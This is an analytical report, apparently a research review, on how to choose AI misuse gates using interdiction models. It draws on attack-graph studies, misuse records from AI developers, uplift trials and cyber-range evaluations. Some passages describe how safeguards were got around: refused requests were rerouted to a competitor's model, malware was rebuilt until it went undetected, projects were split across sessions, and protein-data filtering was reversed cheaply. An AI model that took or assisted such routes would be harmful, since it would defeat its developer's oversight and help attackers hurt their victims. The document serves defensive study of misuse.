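The best place for a sensor is not always where most smugglers start. Suppose that 60% start in the north and 40% in the south, and that without sensors each has a 0.9 chance of getting through. A sensor in the north reduces a northern smuggler's chance only to 0.6, because northern smugglers have a reasonable detour. A sensor in the south reduces a southern smuggler's chance to 0.2. The average chance of getting through is 0.72 with the northern sensor and 0.62 with the southern one, so the sensor should go in the south.

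In AI misuse, an attacker starts with what they already know and own. A gate on basic explanations may set a novice back by months and leave a trained specialist unaffected, so the best gate depends on how many novices and specialists there are and how much harm each could do. The equivalent question for smuggling is hard to answer from border seizures, because nobody counts the smugglers who got through.

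### Computer networks: which flaws to fix

Defenders have better maps in computer security. An attack graph shows how an intruder could move through a network, with links for individual exploits, and defenders can draw much of it by scanning their own machines.

In *Plan Interdiction Games*, Vorobeychik and Pritchard (2018) generated office networks of up to 150 machines and assigned them real software flaws from a US government database. A planning program searched for a way for the attacker to reach a particular file. The defender wanted to fix as few flaws as possible while keeping the attacker's chance of success at or below 5%. Vorobeychik and Pritchard chose flaws one at a time, always the one whose repair reduced the risk most. Fixing fewer than ten of the 104 flaws reduced the risk sharply, so a ranked list worked well.

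In an experiment in the same chapter, Vorobeychik and Pritchard tested two rules, one restricting outgoing connections from the gateways between parts of the network and one restricting outgoing connections from servers. Neither rule made much difference by itself, but together they reduced the attacker's chance of success by 0.15 on average, presumably because an intruder blocked at one kind of machine could still use the other when only one rule was in place. An administrator who ranked the rules by their separate effects would have rejected both.

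The flaws are real, but Vorobeychik and Pritchard derived the odds of exploiting them from a scoring system for the severity of flaws, with a factor of 0.71 for a flaw that is easy to exploit and 0.35 for a difficult one. They added a factor of 0.5 for flaws that give only partial access, which does not come directly from the scoring formula. They set the chance that an attacker holds a secret, unpublished flaw at about 13%, the share of database entries that appeared in a later year than the one in their label. These are sensible substitutes for measurements, but no one had checked them against a record of break-ins, because the networks in the model did not exist.

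Their example of a defender who deliberately leaves a low-stakes target open depends on a similar judgment. The defender has to decide how much each target matters, and an attacker with unusual aims may value them differently. Vorobeychik and Pritchard regard uncertainty about the attacker as a major difficulty. Existing methods could not solve the full version of the game, which includes this uncertainty, even for small networks, though the two researchers had made progress with approximations.

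DuBois and colleagues deal with this uncertainty by assuming a mixture of attackers, who can differ in goals, routes and sophistication. For a case study, they generated a random network with five layers of five nodes and ten possible security controls. Each control protected about 15% of the links, and the defender could use up to four.

The choice of controls depended on how sophisticated the defender expected the attackers to be. A defender who expected only the simplest attackers chose four controls, and only two of them were also chosen by a defender who expected the full range of sophistication. Four of the ten controls never appeared in any plan. Identifying controls to ignore was thus easier than deciding which to buy first, as in the game by Oruganti and colleagues.

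Across 100 random networks, misjudging the attackers' sophistication in either direction made attacks more successful. Underestimating it was slightly worse, which is a mild argument for planning against sophisticated attackers. In the main example, however, the most sophisticated attackers did better against some highly sophisticated defenders than against simpler ones, because they found paths that those defenders had left weak.

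In further tests by DuBois and colleagues, the simple method of adding one control at a time usually achieved more than 99% of the best possible value, far above its guaranteed minimum. All the data were random, so the tests show how the model behaves but provide no evidence about actual intruders.

### When a bottleneck makes the model unnecessary

The value of an interdiction model depends heavily on the number of different routes. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (Kouam and Rass, 2026) compares networks with few and many routes. The defender places sensors without knowing where the attacker is, so treats every position as equally likely. The attacker makes two moves, on average, for each inspection. The next event is therefore an attacker's move with probability 2/3, and the chance of completing n moves before an inspection is (2/3)ⁿ.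 The attacker completes a two-step route before an inspection 44% of the time and a five-step route 13% of the time, which makes long detours unattractive.

Kouam and Rass solved the problem separately for an attacker who knows exactly where the sensors are, one who has a rough idea and one who has no idea. They also tried the simple rule of assuming that the attacker takes the shortest path and protecting that path.

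One network represented a warehouse robot and was based on security researchers' map of the robot's vulnerabilities. It had 16 nodes and 24 links, and one node lay on many of the routes. All three assumptions led to the same plan. With one sensor, the simple rule also produced that plan. With more sensors, the rule did worse than the best plan, and at five it left the attacker a 0.167 chance of success, compared with 0.025.

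The other network represented a web application deliberately left insecure for demonstrations. It had 33 nodes, 57 links and four largely separate lines of attack, with no single node where all four could be blocked. Here the three assumptions led to different plans. Under the best plan, the attacker's chance of success fell from about 0.375 with one sensor to 0.09 with five. With five sensors placed by the shortest-path rule, it was still 0.275, because each sensor merely diverted the attacker to a parallel path.

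An interdiction model is far more useful when a network has many routes than when it has an obvious bottleneck, where an analyst can find the first cut without a model. But with many routes, the model's results also depend on what the attacker knows, which is much harder to find out than the layout of a network. The sensors in the model also never miss, while real sensors and the filters on AI services do.

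Kouam and Rass mapped the web application with an AI tool that searches for vulnerabilities, and they note that different versions of the tool's agent produce different maps. A bottleneck on a map may therefore be a real feature of the network, or it may appear only because the person or program drawing the map missed other routes.

### Attackers that learn their way around

Most evaluations of defensive plans use an attacker that learns nothing from failed attempts. Shin, Zhai and colleagues, in *The Illusion of Optimal Defense* (2026), tested existing plans against an attacker that does learn. They built their network from 1,031 reports on intrusions by 170 groups and in 50 further campaigns. Its 1,110 nodes are attack techniques from a standard catalogue, and its 6,653 links are steps from one technique to another that investigators had observed.

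In an earlier study, some of the same researchers had worked out which techniques a defender should block to stop ransomware. Intruders could start with any of twelve techniques, and blocking 25 others closed every route in the network from those twelve to the final step. They also worked out the best plans for organisations that could block only 5, 10, 15 or 20 techniques.

Shin and colleagues ran two simulated attackers 1,000 times each against every plan. One chose its next step according to how often real groups had taken it. The other learned from what had worked, receiving 1,000 points for success and losing 50 each time it ran into a blocked technique and a tenth of a point for each move. Neither succeeded against 25 blocks. Against each of the smaller plans, the learning attacker succeeded significantly more often than the other. Its success rate usually started low and rose as it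 found ways around the blocks. Even against the larger of these plans, its successful attacks took only 15 to 25 steps on average.

The learning attacker had advantages that a real one might lack. It could attack the same unchanging defences a thousand times, with up to 10,000 steps per attempt, and it lost only points when it was caught. Real intruders may lose their access or go to prison. The experiment shows that when the simulated attacker cannot learn, a fixed plan can look better than it is, but it doesn't show how fast real groups learn. For AI, the conditions could be fairly close to the simulation where a user can rephrase a refused request with almost no effort or penalty, and quite different where a few refusals lead to a ban.

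The perfect result with 25 blocks is weaker evidence than it seems. Those blocks were chosen to close every route in the network, so no simulated attacker could have succeeded. But the network includes only steps that investigators have already seen someone take. A real group could go directly from one technique to another for the first time, which the model treats as impossible.

The plans illustrate the trouble with ranked lists on realistic data. From 5 blocks to 20, each plan contains the one before, except that one technique drops out at 15 and returns at 20. An organisation could reasonably work its way up that list. But the plan changes sharply at 25 blocks, where the aim shifts from hindering attackers to closing every known route. An organisation that had followed the list to 20 would find 17 of its existing defences missing from the new plan. Another set of 25 might overlap more,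 and the plans answer slightly different questions, since the smaller ones also aim to lengthen the routes that remain.

### Simulated success and practical plans

*Operationalizing Cybersecurity Governance for Mitigation Planning with Attack-Path Modeling and Reinforcement Learning* (Huff, Dale and colleagues, 2026) describes a program trained to choose defensive measures within a budget. It faced ten simulated adversaries that followed sequences of techniques modelled on observed attacks. The program chose its measures at the start and could not change them. It held off the attackers in 37.5% of 1,000 trials, compared with 33.9% for a conventional optimisation method.

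In a second set of tests, with more persistent attackers, the figures were 2.6% and 1.8%. The learned program did better in both sets, so the comparison between methods may be fairly trustworthy. The estimated level of protection is less reliable, because a defender who read only the first result would expect to win more than a third of the time, yet defenders in the second set almost always lost. A simulation might likewise help a developer compare two sets of gates without showing whether either is good enough.

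Huff and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini supply some of the inputs by scoring, from 1 to 5, how strongly each of an organisation's security practices supported each defensive measure. They then used the system to draw up plans for two American school districts of similar size. One plan had four measures, and the other had the same four plus a fifth. This overlap suggests that the system is consistent, but Huff and colleagues report no results from putting either plan into practice.

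A plan can also fail in practice simply because people need what it would cut. *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (Ngo, 2026) studies Active Directory, the Microsoft system that most large companies use to manage accounts and permissions. An attack graph of such a system can show which permissions to remove so that an intruder with an ordinary account cannot reach the most powerful accounts, but some of those permissions are essential to the business. Ngo says that earlier work often ignored this and tended to treat the network as fixed, although its links change constantly as people log on and off.

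In Ngo's approach, software shows the administrator one risky path at a time and asks which permissions can be removed. The goal is to separate ordinary accounts from the most powerful ones with as few removals as possible. A later version learns from the administrator's answers and applies them to similar permissions, so it asks fewer questions. An AI developer has the same problem on a larger scale, because it cannot know in advance which researchers or programmers rely on a capability. It could similarly propose a gate to the affected users before imposing it, and recalculate the whole set of gates if their objections ruled it out.

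A model can also include the effects of controls on legitimate users. *Security Games on Series-Parallel Attack Graphs with Adaptive Attackers* (2026) gives each control an adjustable setting, and extreme settings delay attackers but heavily penalise legitimate users. The defender chooses the settings knowing that the attacker will respond optimally, and the attacker can switch to a different control after failing at one. Assuming instead that the attacker follows a simple rule can leave the defender much worse off, which is consistent with what Kouam and Rass found for the shortest-path rule.

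### What a real test would need

In a recent experiment reported in *Bounded Reasoning* (2026), a person defends a network of six nodes against a program that learns as it attacks. On each turn, the person picks a node to protect and the program picks one to target, and the program takes its target if the two choices differ. The simulator uses invented figures for the value of every node and the chance and cost of every exploit. The experiment can show how well people anticipate a learning opponent, but not whether criminals would respond to a set of cuts as an interdiction model predicts.

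The most direct test would be to impose the recommended cuts in some places but not others and compare the attacks. Few organisations would volunteer to go without the cuts, and serious attacks are rare enough that the comparison might take years. Fraud and routine hacking would be easier to study than weapons projects because there are many more attempts.

An easier test could use existing records. Someone could rebuild the network of Shin and colleagues from its older campaigns alone, calculate the best cuts, and count how many later campaigns used a route around them. This would show how quickly such maps go out of date, but not how attackers respond to cuts, since nobody would have made the cuts at the time. AI developers are better placed to study that response because they do impose gates, often on a known date, and have records of what users tried before and after.

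## Observation: where attackers use AI and where their attacks get stuck

AI developers can see what people ask their models to do, and some now publish what they learn about misuse. Google DeepMind has used records of these requests to look for bottlenecks in cyberattacks. This is the closest public work to an interdiction analysis with real data on AI misuse.

### Google DeepMind's bottleneck analysis

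*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa et al., 2025) describes a procedure with four stages: choosing a set of typical attacks, finding the phases of each that take the most resources, testing AI models on the skills those phases need, and using the results to estimate how much AI reduces the resources the attacks take. Defenders can then decide where to act first. The paper compares its set of attacks to the basket of goods that statisticians price every month to measure inflation.

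Rodriguez and colleagues filled the basket by drawing on more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and on Google's records of breaches. Much of the evidence on AI use concerned known hacking groups, from more than 20 countries, that had used Google's Gemini model. The basket has seven types of attack, including phishing (deceptive messages that trick people into giving up passwords or installing malware) and attacks that exploit previously unknown software flaws. They favoured attacks that were common, damaging and likely to benefit from AI, so the basket can't be used to estimate what share of all attacks AI helps with.

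They looked for bottlenecks in breach records and in a survey of ten offensive-security experts at Google. The experts took thirteen notorious attacks from 2010 onwards, such as the WannaCry ransomware outbreak, and estimated what each phase would cost to repeat if a Google security specialist of median skill did the work without AI. A phase counted as a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of the attack's total cost.

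| Phase | What the attacker does | Average share of cost | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | studies the target | 19% | 7 |
| Weaponization | builds the malicious tools | 36% | 9 |
| Delivery | gets them to the target | 8% | 4 |
| Exploitation | uses a flaw to break in | 10% | 4 |
| Installation | secures lasting access | 3% | 2 |
| Command and control | directs the captured machines | 6% | 3 |
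| Actions on objectives | steals data or does damage | 18% | 5 |

These shares limit how much AI can save someone who repeats one of the attacks. Halving the cost of weaponization would make the average attack 18% cheaper, and making installation free would make it 3% cheaper.

Test scores alone can therefore mislead. The first model that Rodriguez and colleagues tested, an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, solved 40% of the challenges on evading detection and only 6% of those on exploiting flaws. They concluded that evaluators of AI were neglecting evasion, which matters mainly during installation and command and control. But those phases make up about a tenth of an attack's cost, so even perfect skill at them would save an attacker little money. Guarding them may still be worthwhile, because an intruder caught there loses everything already spent, which a list of costs doesn't show.

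The estimates also describe the wrong attacker for some purposes. A step that takes a Google specialist three days may be impossible for a novice, who would then get stuck at a phase the survey counts as cheap. The thirteen attacks are famous because they worked, so the survey is missing the attempts that failed halfway, which would show most directly where attackers get stuck. A single case can also change the averages a lot. Without the SolarWinds espionage campaign of 2020, the average cost of the final phase drops from $525,000 to $16,500.

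The test results went out of date within months. The 2025 framework paper used 50 challenges, 12 of them hard, and the model solved one of the hard ones. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Gemini 2.5 models solved 6 of those 12 and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11. A challenge counted as solved if any one of at least ten attempts succeeded. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of 13 new challenges that required a whole attack from start to finish, so skill at each bottleneck was evidently not yet enough to carry out a complete attack. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) describes how, by July 2026, testing firms were building harder benchmarks because the old ones had become too easy for the models. An analyst who ranked capabilities by such scores would have to redo the ranking with almost every model release.

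### No budget and no second route

In interdiction terms, the survey supplies the cost of each link on thirteen separate routes, with no links between them. If a defence raises the cost of one phase, the framework gives a new total for the same attack but does not calculate whether the attacker would now do better with a different one.

Rodriguez and colleagues expect attackers to adapt and plan to update the basket when they do, but an update would record a change of route only after attackers had made it. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) describes one such change. As automatic filters improved, email phishing fell to 6% of intrusions in 2025, and attackers switched to phoning people, often IT help desk staff. Someone who tracked only the cost of email phishing would have thought the filters were increasingly successful and missed the switch to phone calls.

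The framework has no budget either. Google DeepMind (2025) presents it as a way for experts to identify which defences are necessary and how to prioritise them, but it neither limits how many phases they can defend nor measures what legitimate users lose. Without a budget, an analyst can only score each phase separately, which has the same drawbacks as any ranked list.

To assess Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind had experts estimate the cost of each phase of past attacks. It also estimated how much of each phase AI could foreseeably automate, and used the results to judge how well its safeguards would work. One could turn this into an interdiction model by adding alternative attack routes and a price for each safeguard.

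*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) uses flowcharts to trace how a model's capabilities could lead to harm for six kinds of risk, including biological weapons and loss of control over AI. The flowcharts help to find places to intervene, and they cover risks with few or no past incidents. But each follows one example scenario and has no numbers, so it cannot show which intervention would hinder an attacker most.

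### Which phases banned users wanted help with

The largest public count of AI use by attack phase comes from Anthropic. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched 13,873 observed actions to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' techniques under 14 broad aims called tactics. Together, the users sought help with all 14 tactics.

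Most used Claude to prepare their attacks. About 67% used it to develop malware, and 84% used it for some form of evasion, such as disguising code. Far fewer used it once they were inside a victim's network. Of the 832, 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, or moving from one captured machine to others. Lateral movement, gaining higher privileges, taking data out and doing damage together made up under 9% of all observed actions.

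Users who put AI to the rarer uses tended to be more dangerous. Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, and the 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. Some of this gap may exist because the scores partly reflect how harmful the requested activities were. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, though Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed.

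The number of techniques a user employed was a poor guide to how dangerous they were. The highest-scoring user was a group behind an espionage campaign that Anthropic exposed in November 2025. It used 30 techniques, and dozens of medium-risk users each used about as many. The group differed in having software that let Claude carry out one stage after another with little human direction, which ATT&CK has no entry for. In an interdiction model, this ability to string steps together would be a single capability that makes nearly every link easier for the attacker. That is a strong reason to gate it. The reasons against are that ordinary programmers constantly use the same ability and that anyone can download attack software that supplies much of it.

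Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) suggests that much of AI's help with malware added little new. In the median case of AI-assisted malware development, 55 known pieces of malware already did the same job. Fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved techniques with one known example or none. A gate on writing such malware might delay an attacker only by the time needed to find and adapt an existing program, although that could still matter to a beginner. Anthropic contributed some of its results to Verizon's report, so the two are not independent. The data also end in 2025, and CGTN (2026) quotes Verizon's warning that its view of AI as mainly a way to scale up familiar techniques might already be obsolete.

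### The cases of September 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives a quite different picture of which phases attackers use AI in. It covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of the cyber cases, AI agents carried out or coordinated the attack. A Russian espionage group used Claude in every phase, from choosing whom to phish to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. People still chose the targets and decided what to do with the proceeds.

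The two publications selected their cases differently, so they don't show that AI use inside victims' networks jumped from rare to normal. Guru and colleagues included accounts with enough detail to classify. Anthropic says its September cases are not "typical misuse", because it picked the most notable and novel ones.

The espionage group also had agents that checked whether security products had detected its malware and rebuilt the malware until it was no longer detected. Interdiction models usually treat the difficulty of each route as fixed once the defender has moved. Here AI made it easier for the attacker to respond, so a block that would once have held for weeks might hold for much less time.

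In five further cases, scientists used Claude for research on viruses or toxins that could help develop medicines or weapons. Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm, and it withheld the names of the institutions and countries.

In one case, a platform that gave researchers covert access to AI models was set up to use a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days. In another, classifiers restricted a researcher's work to Anthropic's weakest models for several weeks and thousands of messages. The company judged that Claude's help with data analysis and study design was mainly clerical. In a third, a user had the much stronger Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application in about an hour. The classifiers did not stop it, because the application's stated aim was to weaken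 a virus.

The other two cases concerned toxins, and the classifiers mostly did not block this work. Anthropic had designed the classifiers to stop novices from obtaining known weapons, but these users were trained scientists studying new compounds with plausible medical uses. The company concluded that a filter cannot tell good intent from bad in such work and that it should offer its strongest biological capabilities only through trusted access.

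The five cases are weak evidence about which steps matter in biology. An AI company sees work done at a computer, such as planning, analysis and writing, but little of what happens in the laboratory. Counting requests would therefore overstate how much of biological research is desk work. Anthropic says the cases do not show an imminent biological threat from Claude's help. When it searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

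### Why frequent use does not make a step critical

Suppose an attack has two steps. AI cuts the first from 2 days to half a day, and 90 of 100 attackers use it for that. It cuts the second from 30 days to 10, but only 10 attackers use it there. Gating AI help with the first step would add 135 days of work across all attackers, and gating it for the second would add 200. If we ranked the steps by number of requests instead, the first would come out nine times higher.

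Influence campaigns show a similar mismatch. The operators in Anthropic's September cases used AI most visibly for writing, but they got stuck at finding an audience. One French advertising agency used Claude to publish at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 fake news sites, and almost nobody responded to them. The campaigns with the widest genuine reach had state broadcasters to distribute their material. Slowing the writing would have changed little for a campaign with almost no readers.

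Rare use is just as hard to interpret. Few of the 832 banned users asked for help with lateral movement, perhaps because few of them ever got into a network. Those who did may have already had the skill, or good tools that did not need AI. Claude may have been poor at the task, or its safeguards may have put people off. Guru and colleagues note that several techniques common in real intrusions, including manipulating cloud systems, are unusually rare in their data. Attackers do carry out these steps, so their rarity in the data reflects how people used Claude more than how attacks work.

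Some attackers used other companies' models. The September cases include a network of dating apps on which Claude played more than 4,700 invented people in two weeks. Other companies' models suggested replies and produced pictures, and paid workers handled the video calls. Anthropic found this out because it investigated the whole operation. A count of Claude requests would have shown only the conversations.

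### What misuse records can establish

Companies can only record the misuse they catch. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists its sources as detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and public information. Requests for malware are comparatively easy to recognise. But in the September cases, a buyer of military goods for Russia asked for price quotes and supplier lists in requests that each looked routine, and other users split suspicious projects over many sessions. These kinds of activity are probably undercounted.

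Attackers can also hide who they are or work where the company can't see them. One political hacker worked for a month entirely on stolen access keys, so the requests appeared to come from the keys' owners. Others ran AI models on their own machines. Palo Alto Networks' *Incident Response Report* (2026) notes the same problem for investigators on the victims' side, who cannot observe much of attackers' AI use because it takes place on the attackers' own systems.

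The records will also change as companies act on them. After the ATT&CK study, Anthropic adjusted its classifiers to look for the techniques associated with high risk scores. Next year's data may well contain more of those techniques even if attackers behave as before.

Still, a single well-documented case can prove that a link exists. If one group has gone from a stolen password to a company's customer database with an AI agent's help, that step belongs on the map. Cases also show which tools attackers combine and sometimes where they fail. In one weapons project among the September cases, a field test apparently went wrong, and within hours the team asked Claude why. When requests were refused, the biology platform passed them to a competitor, which is the kind of response to a gate that an interdiction model has to predict. A link may also exist without a documented case, since attackers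 may have used it without being caught.

The records cannot show what attackers would have done without the model. The political hacker got into at least 14 of 42 targets with Claude's help. Anthropic tries to judge how much AI adds to the speed, scale and depth of such operations, but unlike researchers running a controlled experiment, it never sees the same person attempt them without AI. A gate on Claude would have protected only two organisations if the hacker could have entered the other 12 anyway, and none if the hacker could have entered all 14 with a freely downloadable model.

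## Controlled experiments: what AI adds at each step and how well gates hold

Experiments can show how people do without AI, a comparison that misuse records lack. If similar groups attempt a task with and without AI, their results show how hard the step is with no gate and with a perfect gate, respectively. The difference is the uplift, which is the most difficulty a gate could add to that step.

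### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports such a trial with 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading AI models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together model a virology workflow. Nobody taught them the techniques or gave them protocols. The main outcome was success at all three core tasks.

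| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the core workflow | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Succeeded at cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (P = 0.059) |
| Succeeded at cell culture, among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 (P = 0.025) |
| Estimated success at a typical task | – | – | 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) |

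P is the chance of seeing at least this large an advantage for the AI group if AI made no difference. Only nine people completed the core workflow, so AI's effect there is very uncertain. AI could have cut the completion rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. The last row pools all five tasks, an analysis Hong and colleagues had not planned in advance. The pooled estimate suggests that the models of that time gave a modest benefit and were unlikely to improve results by more than about 2.6 times.

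The AI group got further before failing. The researchers tracked 22 intermediate steps, and a larger share of the AI group got through at 21 of them. AI users also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. But these gains did not lead to more completed workflows. On another task the models often gave wrong answers, and AI users requested materials sooner but were no more likely to get the right ones. This fits the project model of Brown and colleagues, in which saving time on one task helps little if another task holds up the project. Gating help with cell culture might therefore remove a measurable uplift without much changing the completion rate.

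Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model, and no gate on a language model covers that.

AI helps novices much more when the whole task takes place at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that AI raised novices' accuracy on such tasks from about 5% to over 17% and multiplied their odds of a correct answer by 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On one virology test, novices averaged 0.277 with AI and 0.051 without it. The two studies used different tasks, so their figures are not directly comparable. Still, applying the computer-based figures to every link would probably overstate what a gate could achieve in a laboratory.

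### Simulated networks

In *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, Schachner (2026) followed one student with no hacking experience who attempted security exercises with AI. One student is too few to estimate link costs. Larger hacking experiments had AI models work alone rather than with a person.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research organisation, runs these experiments on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small company. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the steps into nine milestones. According to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, people would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average,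 compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

Results like these could help supply the inputs for an interdiction model because they show how far along a pathway each AI model gets. But if a model gets stuck early, its run doesn't show how it would handle the later steps. For example, Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which concerns the computers that control industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the Institute could not tell how well it would have handled the rest. Starting some runs partway through would test those later steps.

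The results also depend on how many tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) the attacker uses. The Institute limited each run to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached that limit. An analyst would therefore need a curve for each link showing the chance of success at each token budget.

Small gains at each step can double the chance of completing a long attack. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model that completed the attack 30% of the time would succeed at each step 96.3% of the time. To complete it 60% of the time, the model would need to succeed at each step 98.4% of the time. By the same arithmetic, a gate that halved the success rate at any one step would halve the chance of completing the attack, as long as the attacker had no way around the gate.

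Two OpenAI models may illustrate the effect. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the AI security company Irregular gave both models short challenges that each test one type of skill. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% both on simulated network attacks and on finding and exploiting flaws. The older GPT-5.6 Sol was not far behind, with 94% and 85%. But on the UK Institute's hardest range, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

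That range, Zero Energy, has much stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and the Institute did not build an attack path into it. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes how the models found their own. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the costs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 completed runs, and its median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12, and its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

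Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes several ways the test differed from a real attack on a company: the Institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The missing security team matters especially for an interdiction model. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra solved only 52% of challenges on evading detection, hardly more than GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. That weakness does not hinder the attacker on a range where nobody is watching, so an analyst relying on the range would undervalue a defence that exploits it.

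### How quickly the costs change

An analyst measuring the Zero Energy attack would have had to enter an infinite cost with GPT-5.6 Sol, $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. The Institute had spent five months building the range. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the Institute had expected the range to hold for much longer.

Even estimates of the rate of change went out of date. The AI Security Institute tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks take human experts. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 the Institute estimated this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. Over a year, the first rate would multiply the length by about 2.8 and the second by about 5.9. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.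 Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, so the Institute could not use those tasks to measure the limit of its ability.

Performance can jump without a new model. In the Institute's tests, a later version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 for the earlier version, and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10.

A ranking of gates could stay valid despite rapid progress if AI shortened every step by the same factor and the delays from gates shrank in proportion, because the relative times of the routes would not change. Irregular's results suggest that progress is less even. Between the two OpenAI models, the score for finding and exploiting flaws rose by 15 percentage points and the score for evasion rose by one, so an analyst could not simply scale down all the old time estimates by the same factor.

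### Withholding one capability at a time

These experiments compare users with AI to users without it, or one whole model to another. To choose gates, a developer needs to know how the whole pathway changes when a user has all but one or two capabilities.

A factorial trial could measure the effects of gating capabilities separately and together. For two capabilities, four groups would attempt the whole pathway: one with the full model, one without the first capability, one without the second, and one without either. The last group is essential because two gates together can have a far larger effect than their separate effects suggest. Participants would also need to be free to try other methods when a capability was missing, because an interdiction model has to predict how they would respond.

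None of the experiments described here has this design. The closest is in SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). SecureBio, which studies biological risks, tested versions of the same underlying model with different safeguards. In a test about evading safety screening, an early version without the service's classifiers rarely refused requests, while versions with full safeguards refused them all. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the classifiers. The comparison showed which layer of safeguards produced the refusals, which a test of the finished product would not have shown. But it measured answers to benchmark questions, so it could not show how far a person would have got along a pathway.

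A factorial trial with human participants would have to be very large. If completion rates were as low as in the laboratory trial, reliably distinguishing a 6% rate from a 12% rate would require about 350 people per group by the usual statistical standards. A trial of three capabilities would have eight groups, or about 2,800 people.

Testing AI agents on a cyber range would be far cheaper. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 per run, fifty runs with each of eight versions of a model would cost about $67,000, or more if gated versions took longer. Because the full model succeeds every time, the extra time and money the gated versions need might be the most informative measure.

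### Removing data before training

Experiments on gates have made more progress. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), some of them at the UK Institute, studied models that learn patterns in the building blocks of proteins, much as chatbots learn patterns in text. Biologists use such models to predict how proteins behave, and developers typically release them with open weights. The researchers trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on a full set of proteins and on sets with viral proteins removed.

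Filtering mainly hurt performance on viral proteins. On a test of predicting the effects of mutations, unfiltered models improved on both viral and non-viral proteins from the smallest size to the largest. Filtered models made 99% of that improvement on non-viral proteins and 36% on viral ones (95% interval 13% to 60%). For the largest model, filtering reduced the correlation between its predictions and laboratory measurements of viral proteins by 0.124. On another test, predicting which parts of a protein touch, filtering lowered the same model's precision by 2.8 percentage points on viral proteins and raised it by 0.6 on others.

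The 36% also shows that the gate was incomplete. The filtered models trained on no proteins labelled as viral but still got better at predicting viral proteins, presumably because these have much in common with other proteins.

The loss varied widely between viruses. One family accounted for about 78% of the largest model's measured loss at modelling viral sequences, and predictions for some other families barely changed on the mutation test. A developer worried about one of those families would have gained almost nothing from filtering. Widening the filter also had diminishing returns. For a model with 650 million parameters, removing 42 times as many proteins increased the loss on viral sequences by a factor of only about 1.6.

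Durability was the main weakness. Further training restored nearly all the lost performance, and the computing cost less than $80 even for the largest model. This cost rose with model size, so it might become a serious obstacle for much larger models, which Maiwald and colleagues did not test. Their estimate leaves out the work of finding suitable data. They also trained each model only once, and measured skill with viral proteins rather than the ability to cause harm.

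The AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that developers have sometimes used filtering to justify releasing a model's weights. Filtering that costs $80 to reverse is a poor justification by itself, although it may still hinder people who lack the skill to reverse it.

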